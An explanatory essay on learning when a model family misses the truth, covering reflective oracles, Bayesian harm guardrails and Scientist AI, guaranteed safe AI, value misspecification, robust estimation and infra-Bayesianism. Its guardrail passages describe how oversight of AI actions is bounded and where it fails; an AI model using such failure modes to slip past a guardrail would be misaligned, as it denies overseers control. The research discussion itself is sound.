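The argument also applies to any learner that a machine can run. Each one keeps making mistakes in some environment only slightly more complex than itself.

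An AI system faces a related problem because it runs on hardware in the world it is trying to predict. A complete model of that world would have to include the system and its model. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* illustrates this with two agents, Omega and Bob. If Omega can model Bob perfectly, Bob cannot model Omega perfectly, because his model would have to include Omega's model of Bob, and so a complete model of himself. A system that rewrites its own code has the same difficulty, since it needs a model of itself to predict what the change will do.

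### Two learners who model each other

The game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer faced this difficulty in 1993, when they studied players who repeatedly play a game whose rules they know. Each player has a prior over the other's strategies and chooses the best response to it. Kalai and Lehrer proved that if each player's prior gives positive probability to the strategy the other is really using, play eventually comes close to an approximate Nash equilibrium, where no player could gain more than a tiny amount by switching strategies.

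It is difficult to find a class of strategies that meets this condition. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, both players do well if both cooperate, but in any single round each does better by defecting. Suppose every strategy in the class cooperates until a fixed round (possibly never reached) or until the opponent defects, and then defects forever. The best response is to cooperate until just before the opponent seems likely to defect, and then defect. This response is also in the class, so two such players can each have a grain of truth about the other.

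Leike and colleagues point out that adding one more strategy, tit-for-tat, breaks this arrangement. Tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. Suppose Alice defects once, Bob retaliates, and Alice thinks Bob may be playing tit-for-tat. She can now benefit from cooperating once, since that would restore cooperation if she is right. But no strategy in the class cooperates right after the other player has defected. Alice's best strategy therefore falls outside the class that Bob uses to model her, and the same is true with the roles reversed.

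Making the class larger doesn't solve the problem. If it contains every strategy that runs within a time limit, responding well to all of them usually takes longer than the limit. If it contains every computable strategy, the best response is generally uncomputable. The class of all strategies would contain the best response, but it is too large for any prior to give each member a positive probability. Game theorists call the search for a reasonably wide class that contains its own best responses the grain-of-truth problem.

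### Reflective oracles

Leike and colleagues solved the grain of truth problem by giving all players access to a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the oracle. Each question is whether a given program, run on a given input, outputs 1 with a probability greater than some number p. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below, but may answer at random if it is exactly p.

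The oracle avoids a paradox by answering some queries at random. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether the program itself will output 1 with probability above one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. A definite yes or no would be false. But if the oracle answers by flipping a fair coin, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, which is a case where the oracle is allowed to answer at random.

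Players can use the same oracle to choose their moves. To compare two actions whose expected rewards V₁ and V₂ lie between 0 and 1, a player writes a program that outputs 1 with probability (V₁ − V₂ + 1)/2 and asks the oracle whether this probability exceeds one half. If V₁ is 0.7 and V₂ is 0.5, the probability is 0.6, so the oracle answers yes and the player takes action 1. If the actions are equally good, the oracle may answer at random. In matching pennies, this randomness lets both players show heads half the time, which is the only equilibrium of a single round.

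The class of strategies that a program can compute with the oracle's help includes every ordinary computable strategy and the best responses to beliefs about the class. The oracle is uncomputable, but Leike and colleagues proved that some reflective oracles are limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce guesses that converge on the oracle's answers but never indicates when a guess is close. They describe their results as purely theoretical.

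The 2016 paper concentrated on players who don't know the rules of the game and use Thompson sampling. It did not fully prove the original case, in which ordinary Bayesian players know the rules. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter et al., 2025) filled this gap by constructing a strategy within the class that serves as a prior over the whole class, and proving that players who use this prior satisfy Kalai and Lehrer's conditions.

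An earlier impossibility result shows how much depends on the oracle. Dean Foster and Peyton Young argued in 2001 that if the payoffs in matching pennies vary slightly at random, two actions will almost never be exactly equal in value. Rational players will then have no reason to randomise, and they will fail to learn to predict each other. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their framework excludes such payoffs, which can be arbitrary real numbers, and that the oracle can influence the players' beliefs enough to make the values exactly equal. The reply is sound, but it depends on all players consulting the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues call this assumption critical but find it hard to justify. They suggest that it might suit members of a common culture, or parts of a single mind.

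Whether the problem is solved depends on what counts as a solution. Wyeth and colleagues say it is solved, but Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, consider it open despite the progress with reflective oracles. They want learners that run in a reasonable amount of time, and a strategy that a computer can only approximate, with no indication of how close the approximation is, doesn't meet that standard. In their own framework, each hypothesis describes only part of the environment.

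### Specifying, learning and being exact

A learner can sometimes find out that a hypothesis is true without simulating it. A commenter on *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* gives an example with networks of points and lines. One hypothesis labels each network with the size of its largest group of points that are all connected to one another. The other uses the size of the largest group in which no two points are connected. Both numbers are extremely hard to compute for large networks. But a learner that can choose its own examples needs only one, a network of n points with a line between every pair. The first hypothesis labels it n, and the second labels it 1.

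A reply in the same discussion accepts the example but calls such cases contrived. It argues that probably no hypothesis class is practical to specify, feasible to learn, and exact about the real universe. Designers use learning because they don't know most of the information the system needs, and writing down even what they do know would take too much work, so the class must be very broad. The example also shows that finding the right hypothesis may not be enough, since the learner still couldn't predict the label of a large, irregular network.

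A class can have any two of these properties. Solomonoff's family takes a few lines to specify and contains the exact truth if the universe is computable, but no machine can learn with it. Engineers can specify and learn a class of simple mechanical models, but none of these models is exact. A class that contained only the true laws and the true state of the universe would be exact and need no learning, but nobody could write it down. The objection is a judgement about plausibility, not a theorem. It leaves open whether a class that narrowly misses the exact truth can still support useful guarantees.

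### A Bayesian bound on harm

Some safety researchers nevertheless build on the assumption that the hypothesis class contains the true theory of the world. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guardrail that estimates the probability that an AI agent's next action will cause harm and blocks the action if the probability is too high. Because the true probability of harm depends on the true theory, which nobody knows, the researchers look for an upper bound on that probability.

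If a countable set of theories contains the one that generates the data, and the prior gives that theory a probability above zero, then its posterior probability converges to 1 when the observations are independent draws from one distribution and no two theories are identical. A guardrail can use this result by taking the theory with the highest product of posterior probability and predicted harm. After enough data, the true risk will be no higher than the risk under that theory. The theorem doesn't specify how much data is enough.

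Observations of a changing world are not independent, so Bengio and colleagues also prove a bound that does not assume independence. With probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior probability of the true theory never falls below δ times its prior. The guardrail ranks the theories by posterior probability and keeps each one whose probability is at least a fraction α of the total for itself and all theories ranked above it. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory always stays on the list, so the highest risk given by any theory on the list is an upper bound on the true risk.

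In this invented example, α is 0.05 and the guardrail blocks any action with a risk above 0.1:

| Theory | Posterior probability | Combined with all likelier theories | Kept? | Predicted risk of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.60 | Yes | 0.01 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.90 | Yes | 0.02 |
| C | 0.09 | 0.99 | Yes | 0.40 |
| D | 0.01 | 1.00 | No | 0.90 |

The average risk, weighted by posterior probability, is 0.057, so a guardrail that used the average would allow the action. The cautious guardrail uses theory C's estimate of 0.40 and blocks it.

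This kind of caution becomes excessive when the class is wide. Solomonoff's bound on prediction error grows only with the logarithm of the inverse of the true theory's prior probability, but here α has to be as small as the prior itself. If the true theory takes 1,000 bits to describe, a 99 per cent guarantee needs an α below about 10⁻³⁰³, and almost no theory would be removed from the list. For example, a theory that agrees with the true one except that some untried action is disastrous may take only a few dozen more bits to state, and only trying the action could produce evidence against it. Bengio and colleagues list this overcaution as an open problem and suggest that a mentor could demonstrate safe behaviour.

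Their experiment shows the trade-off on a small scale. An agent chooses repeatedly among ten options whose rewards depend on a hidden string of ten bits, and a reward above a certain threshold sets off an explosion that ends the game. There are 1,024 possible strings, all equally likely at first, so a 95 per cent guarantee requires an α below about 0.00005. The guardrail blocked almost every action when α was close to zero, so explosions were rare but the agent earned little. With α close to 1, it blocked few actions and explosions were common. At values in between, the guardrail did about as well as one that used the average risk, which has no such guarantee. The true theory was on the list by design, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when it is missing.

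Bengio and colleagues discuss the case where the hypothesis class doesn't contain the true theory, for independent observations. The posterior then concentrates on the theories closest to the truth, as it does for other misspecified learners. But this doesn't preserve the bound on harm, because the closest theory can still be wrong about what is harmful. They hope future bounds will need only partial explanations of the data, so that no single theory has to describe everything correctly.

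### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) makes the same Bayesian approach part of a plan for a complete system, Scientist AI, which is meant to explain the world without pursuing goals in it. Its world model generates theories that could account for the data. Its inference machine, a neural network, answers questions by averaging the theories' predictions, weighted by their posterior probabilities. People could use the system for research or as a guardrail that checks the actions of other AI systems.

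Bengio and colleagues state the assumption about the true theory less formally. They say that the family of theories must be expressive enough, and that placing no limit on a theory's length can achieve this. As in Solomonoff's scheme, a theory's prior probability falls exponentially with its length. The family then contains the truth if the world has some finite description in the chosen language. They leave open which language to use and whether Bayesian methods are neutral enough about the choice of theories.

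This design has the advantage of not committing to one explanation when several fit the data. If two theories fit equally well and only one predicts that an action is dangerous, ordinary training may settle on either, while averaging over both still gives the danger some weight. Bengio and colleagues also expect the system to become safer with more computing power, because its training has a single best solution that a larger network will approximate more closely. But that solution is the posterior over the chosen family of theories, so if none of them is true, more computing power only brings the network closer to the wrong posterior.

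The practical evidence is limited. Bengio and colleagues write that AI systems with an explicit world model lead in games and simulations, where the rules are known in advance, but have generally done less well when they must learn the model. When they wrote, researchers had tested the proposed methods for approximating the posterior only on specialised theories that a fairly small network could write out.

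### Models that are conservative instead of exact

Dalrymple and colleagues set out a broader programme in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), in which an AI system comes with a quantitative guarantee. The guarantee rests on three components: a world model that describes how the system's actions affect its environment, a safety specification that defines which outcomes are unacceptable, and a verifier that checks that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee may be an upper bound on the probability of an unacceptable outcome, and the world model may be a set or a distribution of models. The harm bound of Bengio and colleagues is a proposal for the verifier.

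A proof about a model protects people only if the model is right about the world. Under the programme, the model must cover every effect that matters to the specification and, where possible, should overestimate the range of what could happen, but it doesn't have to be complete. How much detail it needs depends on the specification and on where the system will operate.

Suppose a delivery robot must never hit a pedestrian while it is moving. A conservative model could allow people to walk in any direction at up to 3 metres per second, whereas an exact model would have to predict each person's path. If the robot travels at 1 metre per second and can stop in half a second, it covers at most 0.5 metres while braking, and a pedestrian covers at most 1.5 metres. The robot is therefore safe if it starts to brake whenever someone comes within 2 metres. This proof holds for every way of walking that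 the model allows, so it holds for the true one without anyone having to identify it.

The robot performs less well, since it will often stop for people who were going to walk past. What the model does assert must also still be true. If a person runs at 5 metres per second, they cover 2.5 metres while the robot brakes, and the guarantee no longer applies. Engineers can measure how fast pedestrians move and set a generous upper limit. They have no comparable figure for a system that advises a government or writes software, because the effects that matter are much harder to list, let alone limit. In 2024 Bengio and colleagues considered it an open question whether the programme could be carried out at all.

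## The case for assuming the model is wrong

Anyone who tries to get the model right has to choose among candidate model families, usually by checking which one predicts best. Steinhardt and Evans argue that this can select the wrong family no matter how much data there is. Being badly wrong about what a person wants may barely reduce a model's accuracy, so that model can predict better than one that has the goal right but makes small mistakes elsewhere.

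### A hundred days of boring work

In their example, someone spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve an important goal on day 100. A system that models the person as enjoying boring tasks predicts 99 of the 100 days correctly. A system with a fully correct model of the goal predicts all 100, but one whose model is even slightly wrong can be less than 99 per cent accurate.

Scoring the models on probabilities doesn't remove the problem. Suppose the first model gives the boring task a probability of 99 per cent each day. The second model includes the person's goal and predicts that day 100 will be different, but it slightly overestimates the chance of a day off, so it gives only 94 per cent each day to what the person does. The first model's probability for the whole record is 0.99⁹⁹ × 0.01, or about 0.0037. The second model's is 0.94¹⁰⁰, or about 0.0021. With data from 20 such people, a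 Bayesian learner that starts with even odds will favour the first model by about 126,000 to 1.

The mistake shows up when circumstances change. If a shortcut to the goal appears, the first model predicts that the person will ignore it and carry on with the boring task.

A correct theory of a mechanism need not give the most accurate predictions. Steinhardt and Evans grant that it is reasonable to expect the correct model to win once the predictions are fine enough, because people who work towards a goal behave differently in detail from people who enjoy the work. But they point to the history of language modelling. Linguistic theory holds that sentences have a tree structure, yet the models that best predicted the next word when they wrote treated text as little more than a chain of words. The trees made a difference only in uncommon sentences. Large neural networks have since replaced those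 models, and they don't build in trees either.

The available data make people's plans even harder to infer. Internet companies mostly hold short snapshots of many people, not long records of each. Steinhardt and Evans compare this to election polls that question different voters each time. If a candidate's support rises by 2 points after a speech, 2 per cent of voters may have switched to her, or 6 per cent may have switched to her and 4 per cent away. Similarly, people who do different things on the same day may have different plans or be at different stages of the same plan. Some companies follow individuals for years, but only online. Their records might include a student reading course notes most evenings but not the student taking the exam.

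Steinhardt and Evans suggest identifying the predictions most relevant to the reward and focusing on those, which in their example are the predictions about day 100. But a designer who already knows which day matters knows much of what the system was supposed to learn.

### Predictions about worlds that never happened

Steinhardt proposes a stricter standard than accuracy on the data at hand. He would call a parameter value good if it predicts well across a wide variety of distributions, including counterfactual ones that would arise if someone changed something about the world. No straight line fitted to the quadratic meets this standard. The economist's model of cold drinks also fails, because it predicts wrongly for the stall that opens only on warm days.

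To meet the standard for a latent variable, a model must match reality in every aspect that would affect behaviour in any of the counterfactual worlds. Steinhardt's more serious example is the design of timber auctions. The seller has seen bids only under the existing rules but needs to know how the same firms would bid under new ones, which depends on what the timber is worth to them.

Steinhardt admits that it is unclear how to train a system to meet this standard, since nobody observes the counterfactuals. He claims only that the standard defines a goal with good properties. He would also like benchmarks that test for it, and he notes that a conversation can do so because the questioner can pose a series of hypotheticals. One commenter on the essay could not see how counterfactuals avoid misspecification, since a model of a counterfactual can be misspecified too. This is a valid objection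 to counterfactuals as a method for building models, but Steinhardt was offering a way to judge models.

The standard is still too weak for learning what people value. The hypothesis that a smoker values smoking can meet it, because that hypothesis may also predict well across many counterfactuals. Steinhardt and Evans mention a possible solution, relying on the choices people make after long thought, expert advice or a trial period, but they say that turning this into a workable algorithm is an unsolved problem.

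### Saying less about the data

If a complete description of the data is bound to be wrong somewhere, a designer can use a partially specified model, which specifies some properties of the data and leaves the rest open. The alternative is to widen the family of models until it contains the truth, but finite data limits how far that can go. Even if the family contains every computer program, a given amount of data only allows the learner to choose among programs up to a certain length. If the program that describes nature is longer, the family the learner can choose from is still misspecified.

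Econometricians have used partially specified models for decades, often with the method of moments. A moment is the average of some quantity, such as x² or xy. The analyst works out an equation that the true averages must satisfy if the model's assumptions hold, substitutes the sample averages, and solves for the unknown parameter.

Suppose y = wx + v, where the noise v averages zero at every value of x. Then x(y − wx) must also average zero, which gives

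w = E[xy] / E[x²].

The noise can have any shape, and its spread can change with x.

In an invented example, a courier needs 1 minute per kilometre, plus a delay per kilometre that varies from trip to trip. The delay follows an exponential distribution with an average of 1 minute, so the true average is 2 minutes per kilometre. An analyst who uses the moment equation gets 2. A second analyst, worried about outliers, uses maximum likelihood and assumes that the noise follows a Laplace distribution, which is symmetric and heavy-tailed. This amounts to fitting the median, which gives 1.69 with unlimited data. The second analyst's error comes from an assumption about the noise that wasn't needed to estimate the average.

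The moment estimate also stays at 2 if the courier switches to longer trips, but only because average time is proportional to distance. Otherwise the estimate would depend on which trips were in the data, just as the lines fitted to the quadratic depended on their data.

### Measuring error without the answers

When a system moves to a new setting, its operators usually have plenty of inputs but no correct answers to check its outputs against. Steinhardt and Liang (2016), in *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure*, show how to estimate the system's error without those answers. They acknowledge that this requires some assumptions, because unlabelled inputs alone don't show how the answers depend on them. They assume that the input splits into three parts, or views, that are independent of one another once the true answer is fixed.

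A simplified case shows why this is enough. Three classifiers each look at a different view and answer yes or no. Each is equally accurate whether the truth is yes or no, and their mistakes are independent. If classifier i is right with probability pᵢ, let aᵢ = 2pᵢ − 1. Classifiers 1 and 2 then agree with probability (1 + a₁a₂)/2, and the other pairs follow the same rule. Suppose that on unlabelled data classifiers 1 and 2 agree 74 per cent of the time, 1 and 3 agree 66 per cent, and 2 and 3 agree 62 per cent. This gives

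a₁a₂ = 0.48, a₁a₃ = 0.32, a₂a₃ = 0.24,

so a₁² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64. If a₁ is 0.8, classifier 1 is right 90 per cent of the time, and the other two are right 80 and 70 per cent of the time.

The equations also allow a₁ = −0.8, in which case all three classifiers are usually wrong. Agreement cannot rule this out, because unlabelled data would look exactly the same if the meanings of yes and no were swapped. Steinhardt and Liang therefore compute the lowest error over all ways of reassigning the labels, which equals the true error as long as the system's answers still match the right labels on average.

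Philip Dawid and Allan Skene used agreement in this way in 1979, for plain right-or-wrong answers. Steinhardt and Liang extend it to systems that output graded scores, where a full model of the scores would need infinitely many parameters. Let hᵥ(i) be the score that view v gives to answer i, let Mᵥ(i, j) be the average of that score when the true answer is j, and let fⱼ be the frequency of answer j. Independence then implies

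E[h₁(a) h₂(b) h₃(c)] = Σⱼ fⱼ M₁(a, j) M₂(b, j) M₃(c, j).

The left side can be estimated from unlabelled data. This equation and similar ones for single views and pairs of views determine the averages and frequencies on the right, up to the order of the answers, and the system's error can be calculated from them. The number of examples required depends on the number of possible answers but not on the number of parameters in the system. The result holds even if the system's model is misspecified and the new inputs look nothing like the training data.

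Steinhardt and Liang tested the method on images of handwritten digits. They assembled each image from three pictures of the same digit, taking every third pixel from each, and then changed the brightness of the test images by increasing amounts. The method estimated the error accurately at every brightness level. Because the three parts of each image were independent by construction, the experiment doesn't show how often real inputs come in three independent parts.

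Dependence between views can make the accuracy estimates badly wrong. Suppose all three classifiers are right 70 per cent of the time, but the first two always make the same mistakes. Those two always agree with each other, and each agrees with the third 58 per cent of the time. The calculation above then gives 100 per cent accuracy for the first two and 58 per cent for the third. A fourth, independent classifier would reveal the error, because the calculation with classifiers 1, 3 and 4 gives 70 per cent for classifier 1. With only two views, there is no exact answer. Steinhardt and Liang left open whether two views could at least give an upper limit on the error, and how much dependence between three views the method could tolerate.

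### Two chances to be right

A different technique uses two models and needs only one of them to be correct. It comes from research on missing data. Suppose a survey goes to a population that is half young and half old, and only some people reply. Let x be a person's age group, y their answer, and t equal 1 if they replied and 0 if they did not. One model, m̂(x), predicts the answer. The other, p̂(x), predicts the probability of a reply. The doubly robust estimate of the average answer is the average over everyone surveyed of

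m̂(x) + (t / p̂(x)) · (y − m̂(x)).

The first term uses the model to predict each person's answer. The second corrects these predictions using the model's errors on people who replied, giving more weight to those from groups that rarely reply.

Say the young would answer 40 on average and the old 60, so the true average is 50. If 20 per cent of the young reply and 80 per cent of the old, the replies average 56.

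| Model of the answers | Model of who replies | Estimate (truth: 50) |
|---|---|---|
| Right: 40 and 60 | Wrong: 50% for everyone | 50 |
| Wrong: 56 for everyone | Right: 20% and 80% | 50 |
| Wrong: 56 for everyone | Wrong: 50% for everyone | 56 |

In a large sample, the error of the estimate is the average of (p/p̂ − 1)(m − m̂), where p and m are the true values and p̂ and m̂ are the two models' estimates of them. If either model is right, one factor is zero, so the error is zero. If both are close, the error is an average of products of two small numbers.

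In *Demystifying Double Robustness*, Kang and Schafer (2008) tested doubly robust methods when the models of the answers and of who responds are both somewhat wrong, as they usually are. In their simulation, the true average is 210, but the people who respond average 200. The analyst sees only distorted versions of the four variables that affect both the answers and who responds. The obvious models are therefore wrong, but they pass the usual checks. In one sample, the model of the answers explained 81 per cent of the variation, and its predictions had a correlation of about 0.9 with those of the correct model. None of the doubly robust methods they tried did better than predicting the missing answers by regression. They concluded that, in at least some settings, "two wrong models are not better than one". One source of trouble is the division by p̂, because a small error in p̂ for people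 who almost never reply causes a large error in their weight.

The technique also assumes that, among people with the same x, whether someone replies is unrelated to their answer. Kang and Schafer adopt this assumption as a benchmark but consider it unrealistic in many applications. If unhappy people of every age are less likely to reply, neither kind of model will fix the estimate using age alone, even if the model looks correct.

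Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, apply the idea to reinforcement learning from human feedback. They want to estimate how often raters would prefer a new system's responses to those of a reference system, which produced the responses in the training data. One model, ĝ(x, y, y′), gives the probability that a rater prefers response y to response y′ for prompt x. The other, π̂ref(y | x), gives the probability that the reference system produces y. For each prompt, the data contain two responses, y₁ and y₂, and a choice Z, which is 1 if the rater preferred y₁ and 0 otherwise. If π is the new system, the estimate is the average over the data of

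½ E[ĝ(x, y, y₁) + ĝ(x, y, y₂)] + ½ [π(y₁|x)/π̂ref(y₁|x) − π(y₂|x)/π̂ref(y₂|x)] · [Z − ĝ(x, y₁, y₂)],

where the expectation runs over responses y from the new system. As in the survey, the first part relies on a model of the answers and the second corrects it with observed errors.

This approach suits chatbots. The Bradley–Terry model of preferences is probably wrong, since it implies, for example, that people never prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. But developers who generated the responses with their own system can look up the exact reference probabilities, so one of the two models is sure to be correct. They lose that advantage when the responses came from someone else's system or from a mixture of several.

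Xu and colleagues tested the estimator on film reviews, where they knew the true preference rate was 0.681. They made the preference model wrong by replacing it with random numbers, and the reference model wrong by using a version of the system without its fine-tuning. The error became small as data accumulated when only one model was wrong, but when both were wrong it was much larger and hardly improved after 800 examples.

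They also trained chatbots this way. On a summarisation task with a misspecified reference model, their method won between 57.5 and 98.5 per cent of comparisons against seven variants of direct preference optimisation, a common training method that depends on the reference model. On dialogue, the Bradley–Terry version won 57 per cent of comparisons against a standard reinforcement-learning method and roughly tied with direct preference optimisation. GPT-4o judged these comparisons, so the results reflect another language model's preferences. The theory also requires that the new system rarely give responses that the reference system would almost never produce, because they would make the ratio in the formula extremely large. The method estimates what raters choose, so if raters share a mistake, such as rewarding flattery, even a perfect estimate will include it.

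### Competing with the best of a wrong family

One can also give up on finding the correct model and offer an agnostic guarantee, which is a guarantee of doing nearly as well as the best model in the family. David Haussler developed the theory in 1992, and in 1994 Michael Kearns, Robert Schapire and Linda Sellie studied when a computer can achieve this guarantee in a reasonable time.

Suppose a finite family contains 1,000 classifiers, and each is tested on the same 10,000 independent labelled examples. With 95 per cent probability, every classifier's error rate on the examples is within 2.3 percentage points of its true error rate. The classifier that does best on the examples is then at most 4.6 points worse than the best in the family, whether or not any of them is good. If one of the classifiers were perfect, then with the same probability any classifier that made no mistakes on the examples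 would have a true error rate below 0.1 per cent. The agnostic margin of 4.6 points is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples, while the 0.1 per cent bound is inversely proportional to the number itself.

The guarantee only limits how much worse the learner can do than the best classifier, so if the best classifier is wrong 40 per cent of the time, the learner may be wrong 44.6 per cent of the time. The guarantee also does not hold if future cases come from a different distribution.

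Marsden, Duchi and Valiant (2021), in *On Misspecification in Prediction Problems and Robustness via Improper Learning*, found that a learner can incur extra loss by predicting only with members of a wrong family. They study learners that predict probabilities, and usually score them by log loss, minus the logarithm of the probability given to the outcome. Regret is the learner's total loss minus that of the best single member. They write γ for how far the true distribution may be from the family, measured by the largest difference in the probability of any event. For a broad class of families, a learner that must always predict with one member can have regret of at least order √(γn) after n observations. If the learner may average the members' predictions, it can keep its regret to about d log n, where d is the number of parameters, whatever process generates the data.

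The fair coin from earlier, with its two hypotheses of 1/3 and 2/3 for heads, is a small example of this. A learner that must pick one hypothesis before each flip has the same expected loss whichever it picks. But the hypothesis that looks better in hindsight is the one that favored the side that came up more often, so its total loss is lower on average than the learner's. After 10,000 flips the learner's expected regret is about 28, and it grows with the square root of the number of flips.

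A learner that averages the two members, weighted by their posterior probabilities, gives every sequence at least half the probability that the better member gives it. Its regret is therefore at most log 2, or about 0.69, on sequences of any length. This is the argument behind Solomonoff's bound, with the best member of the family in place of the truth.

Vladimir Vovk's algorithm, which Marsden and colleagues use, weights each member by e^(−ηL), where L is the member's loss so far and η is a constant that depends on the type of loss. For log loss, η is 1 and the weights are the ordinary Bayesian posterior. So a Bayesian learner already has this protection if it averages over its whole posterior, but not if it acts only on its most probable hypothesis.

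The size of the penalty depends on the model family. The √(γn) figure is the worst case within distance γ, and the penalty for linear regression is much smaller. For logistic regression, a standard model of yes-or-no outcomes, the figure applies until the number of observations is exponentially large in the most extreme log-odds the family can express. By the paper's formula, that is roughly 59,000 observations for log-odds of 20 and 340 billion for log-odds of 40.

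Exact averaging is slow, so in their experiments Marsden and colleagues fitted the model to random subsets of the data and averaged the fits, giving more weight to those that predicted better. One task was to tell handwritten 3s from 8s when up to 20 per cent of the images were typed digits, which the underlying network had not been trained on. As the share of typed digits rose, the averaged predictor stayed stable while the single best fit got worse. The test was small, with at most 200 training examples.

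Averaging also doesn't bring the learner much closer to the truth in the long run. When the family has a unique best member and the problem is otherwise well behaved, the averaged predictions converge to that member's predictions. Marsden and colleagues give an example where no single member has any predictive value but a mixture of two predicts perfectly. How to find the best mixtures efficiently remains an open question.

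### Weaker assumptions, narrower promises

One objection is that every method still assumes something. The courier's average time must be proportional to distance, the three views must be independent, and one of the two survey models must be right. A designer who can't describe the world correctly may get these assumptions wrong too, as in the example of the two classifiers with identical mistakes.

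Vovk's algorithm comes closest to an exception, since its guarantee holds for any sequence of outcomes, given limits on the size of the inputs and parameters. The guarantee can be this broad because it doesn't cover how good the best member is. The other methods have stronger guarantees but need more assumptions. Those assumptions concern a few features of the data rather than all of them, and some can be tested. For instance, an extra view can reveal dependence. Being able to test assumptions is an advantage over a full model, though it helps only if someone runs the test.

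These guarantees concern things people could in principle observe, such as labels, survey replies, ratings and the next coin flip. That is a harder limit for anyone who wants to learn human values, because none of these observations would let us tell whether the smoker wants to smoke.

This research aims to find assumptions that are weak enough to believe but strong enough to be useful. Steinhardt and Liang compare the aim to a software contract, under which a system performs as promised if a stated condition holds. Most machine learning methods guarantee only that performance will carry over if new data resemble the old. It is unclear whether partially specified models can provide better guarantees for systems as complex as current ones, or only for simple problems and very cautious predictions.

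The programme also has to extend from predictors to agents. An agent's actions change what it observes next, which makes agnostic guarantees much harder to get in reinforcement learning. One line of work, including the 2026 paper by Kosoy and Pathak, gives the agent partially specified hypotheses. Another limits how hard the agent pursues the learned reward, because that reward may be wrong. Quantilizers do this by choosing at random among fairly good actions.

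## Learning with hypotheses that describe only part of the world

A forecaster can score every model in its family on every observation, because once the coin has landed heads, the forecaster knows how well each forecast would have done, including those it didn't make. Agnostic guarantees for prediction therefore loosen only slowly as the family grows. In the earlier example with 10,000 labelled cases, going from 1,000 classifiers to a million would widen the margin of error only from 2.3 to about 3.0 percentage points.

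An agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. Suppose it must open a lock with 20 turns, each left or right, and is rewarded only if the whole sequence is correct. There are about a million sequences and a failed attempt rules out just one, so the agent needs about half a million attempts on average. A guarantee of doing nearly as well as the best of these million policies is therefore useless to an agent with time for only a thousand attempts.

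In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown rewards. Kosoy and Pathak note that regret against the best policy in a class generally grows with the square root of the number of policies, and that impossibility results are easy to prove for infinite classes. They add that in full reinforcement learning, where actions also change the situation the agent faces next, an agnostic guarantee usually requires an infeasible amount of data.

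Regret against the best action in hindsight is a doubtful benchmark when the environment reacts to the agent, because other people might have behaved differently if the agent had taken that action. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, cite a family of problems in which this regret grows exponentially with episode length. They also criticize the usual ways of relaxing realizability. For example, some guarantees weaken gradually as the model gets further from the truth, but they typically require the model to be nearly right in every situation, and realistic approximations become inaccurate outside a limited range.

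An agent can do well under every hypothesis in a broad class and still behave badly outside it. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, a 2023 essay usually credited to David Matolcsi, gives an example. An agent chooses between two levers, one of which always gives a higher loss, and sees a light that is on or off in each round. Its hypotheses all treat the rounds as independent. Its policy is to pull the worse lever for as long as the light strictly alternates, then switch to the better one for good. Under any of its hypotheses the alternation soon breaks, so the agent pulls the worse lever in fewer than three rounds on average. If the light really does alternate, it pulls the worse lever forever. The policy is contrived, as the essay acknowledges, but a guarantee that allows it is weak. Widening the class to cover alternating lights only moves the problem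 to a more complicated sequence.

### Sets of distributions in place of one

The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy and her collaborator Alexander Appel developed infra-Bayesianism to get guarantees in this situation. In the AXRP podcast episode *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), she described its purpose as analysing reinforcement learning when one cannot assume that the environment is in the hypothesis class. They published the founding text under their forum names, Diffractor and Vanessa. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020) proposes assuming only that the environment has some properties that are easy to compute. In one of their examples, every other bit of a sequence is 0, and a learner can discover and use that pattern without having any view about the remaining bits.

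To express such a hypothesis, they replace the single probability distribution with a credal set containing every distribution that fits what the hypothesis asserts. The agent assigns no probabilities within the set. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty, meaning uncertainty that nobody can quantify. For a credal set K and a reward r(a, y) that depends on the action a and the outcome y, the maximin rule is to choose the action that maximises

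min over P in K of E[r(a, y)], with y drawn from P.

A credal set must be closed and convex, so it includes all mixtures of its members. Adding these mixtures never changes the worst case.

The idea is much older than infra-Bayesianism. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) introduces it with a classic experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 balls in unknown proportions. People usually value a $100 bet on red from the second urn the same as one on black, but less than either bet on the first urn. No single distribution can explain this, since a Bayesian's values for red and black from the same urn must add up to $100. Suppose someone considers any proportion of red between 40 and 60 per cent possible. Under the maximin rule, each bet on the second urn is worth $40, and each bet on the first is still worth $50.

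### A bet against a predictor

In *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, the same rule protects an agent from a predictor called Omega. Omega asks the agent one of two yes-or-no questions, each equally likely to have the answer yes or no. The agent may bet on yes, bet on no or decline, and wins $1.10 for a correct bet or loses $1 for a wrong one. Omega is good at predicting both the answers and the agent's bets.

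Bob, a Bayesian, assumes that his bet has no influence on the answer. He expects to gain ½ × 1.10 − ½ × 1 = $0.05, so he bets. But Omega asks him a question that he will get wrong whenever there is one, and he would get both right only a quarter of the time. His true expected payoff is

¼ × 1.10 − ¾ × 1 = −$0.475.

Bob may keep losing even if he learns from his losses. If he always bets on yes, he will notice that the answer is no three times in four, but when he switches to no, Omega switches too. To escape, he needs a hypothesis in which the question depends on how he is going to bet. This is reasonable to believe about a predictor, but he must have thought of it beforehand.

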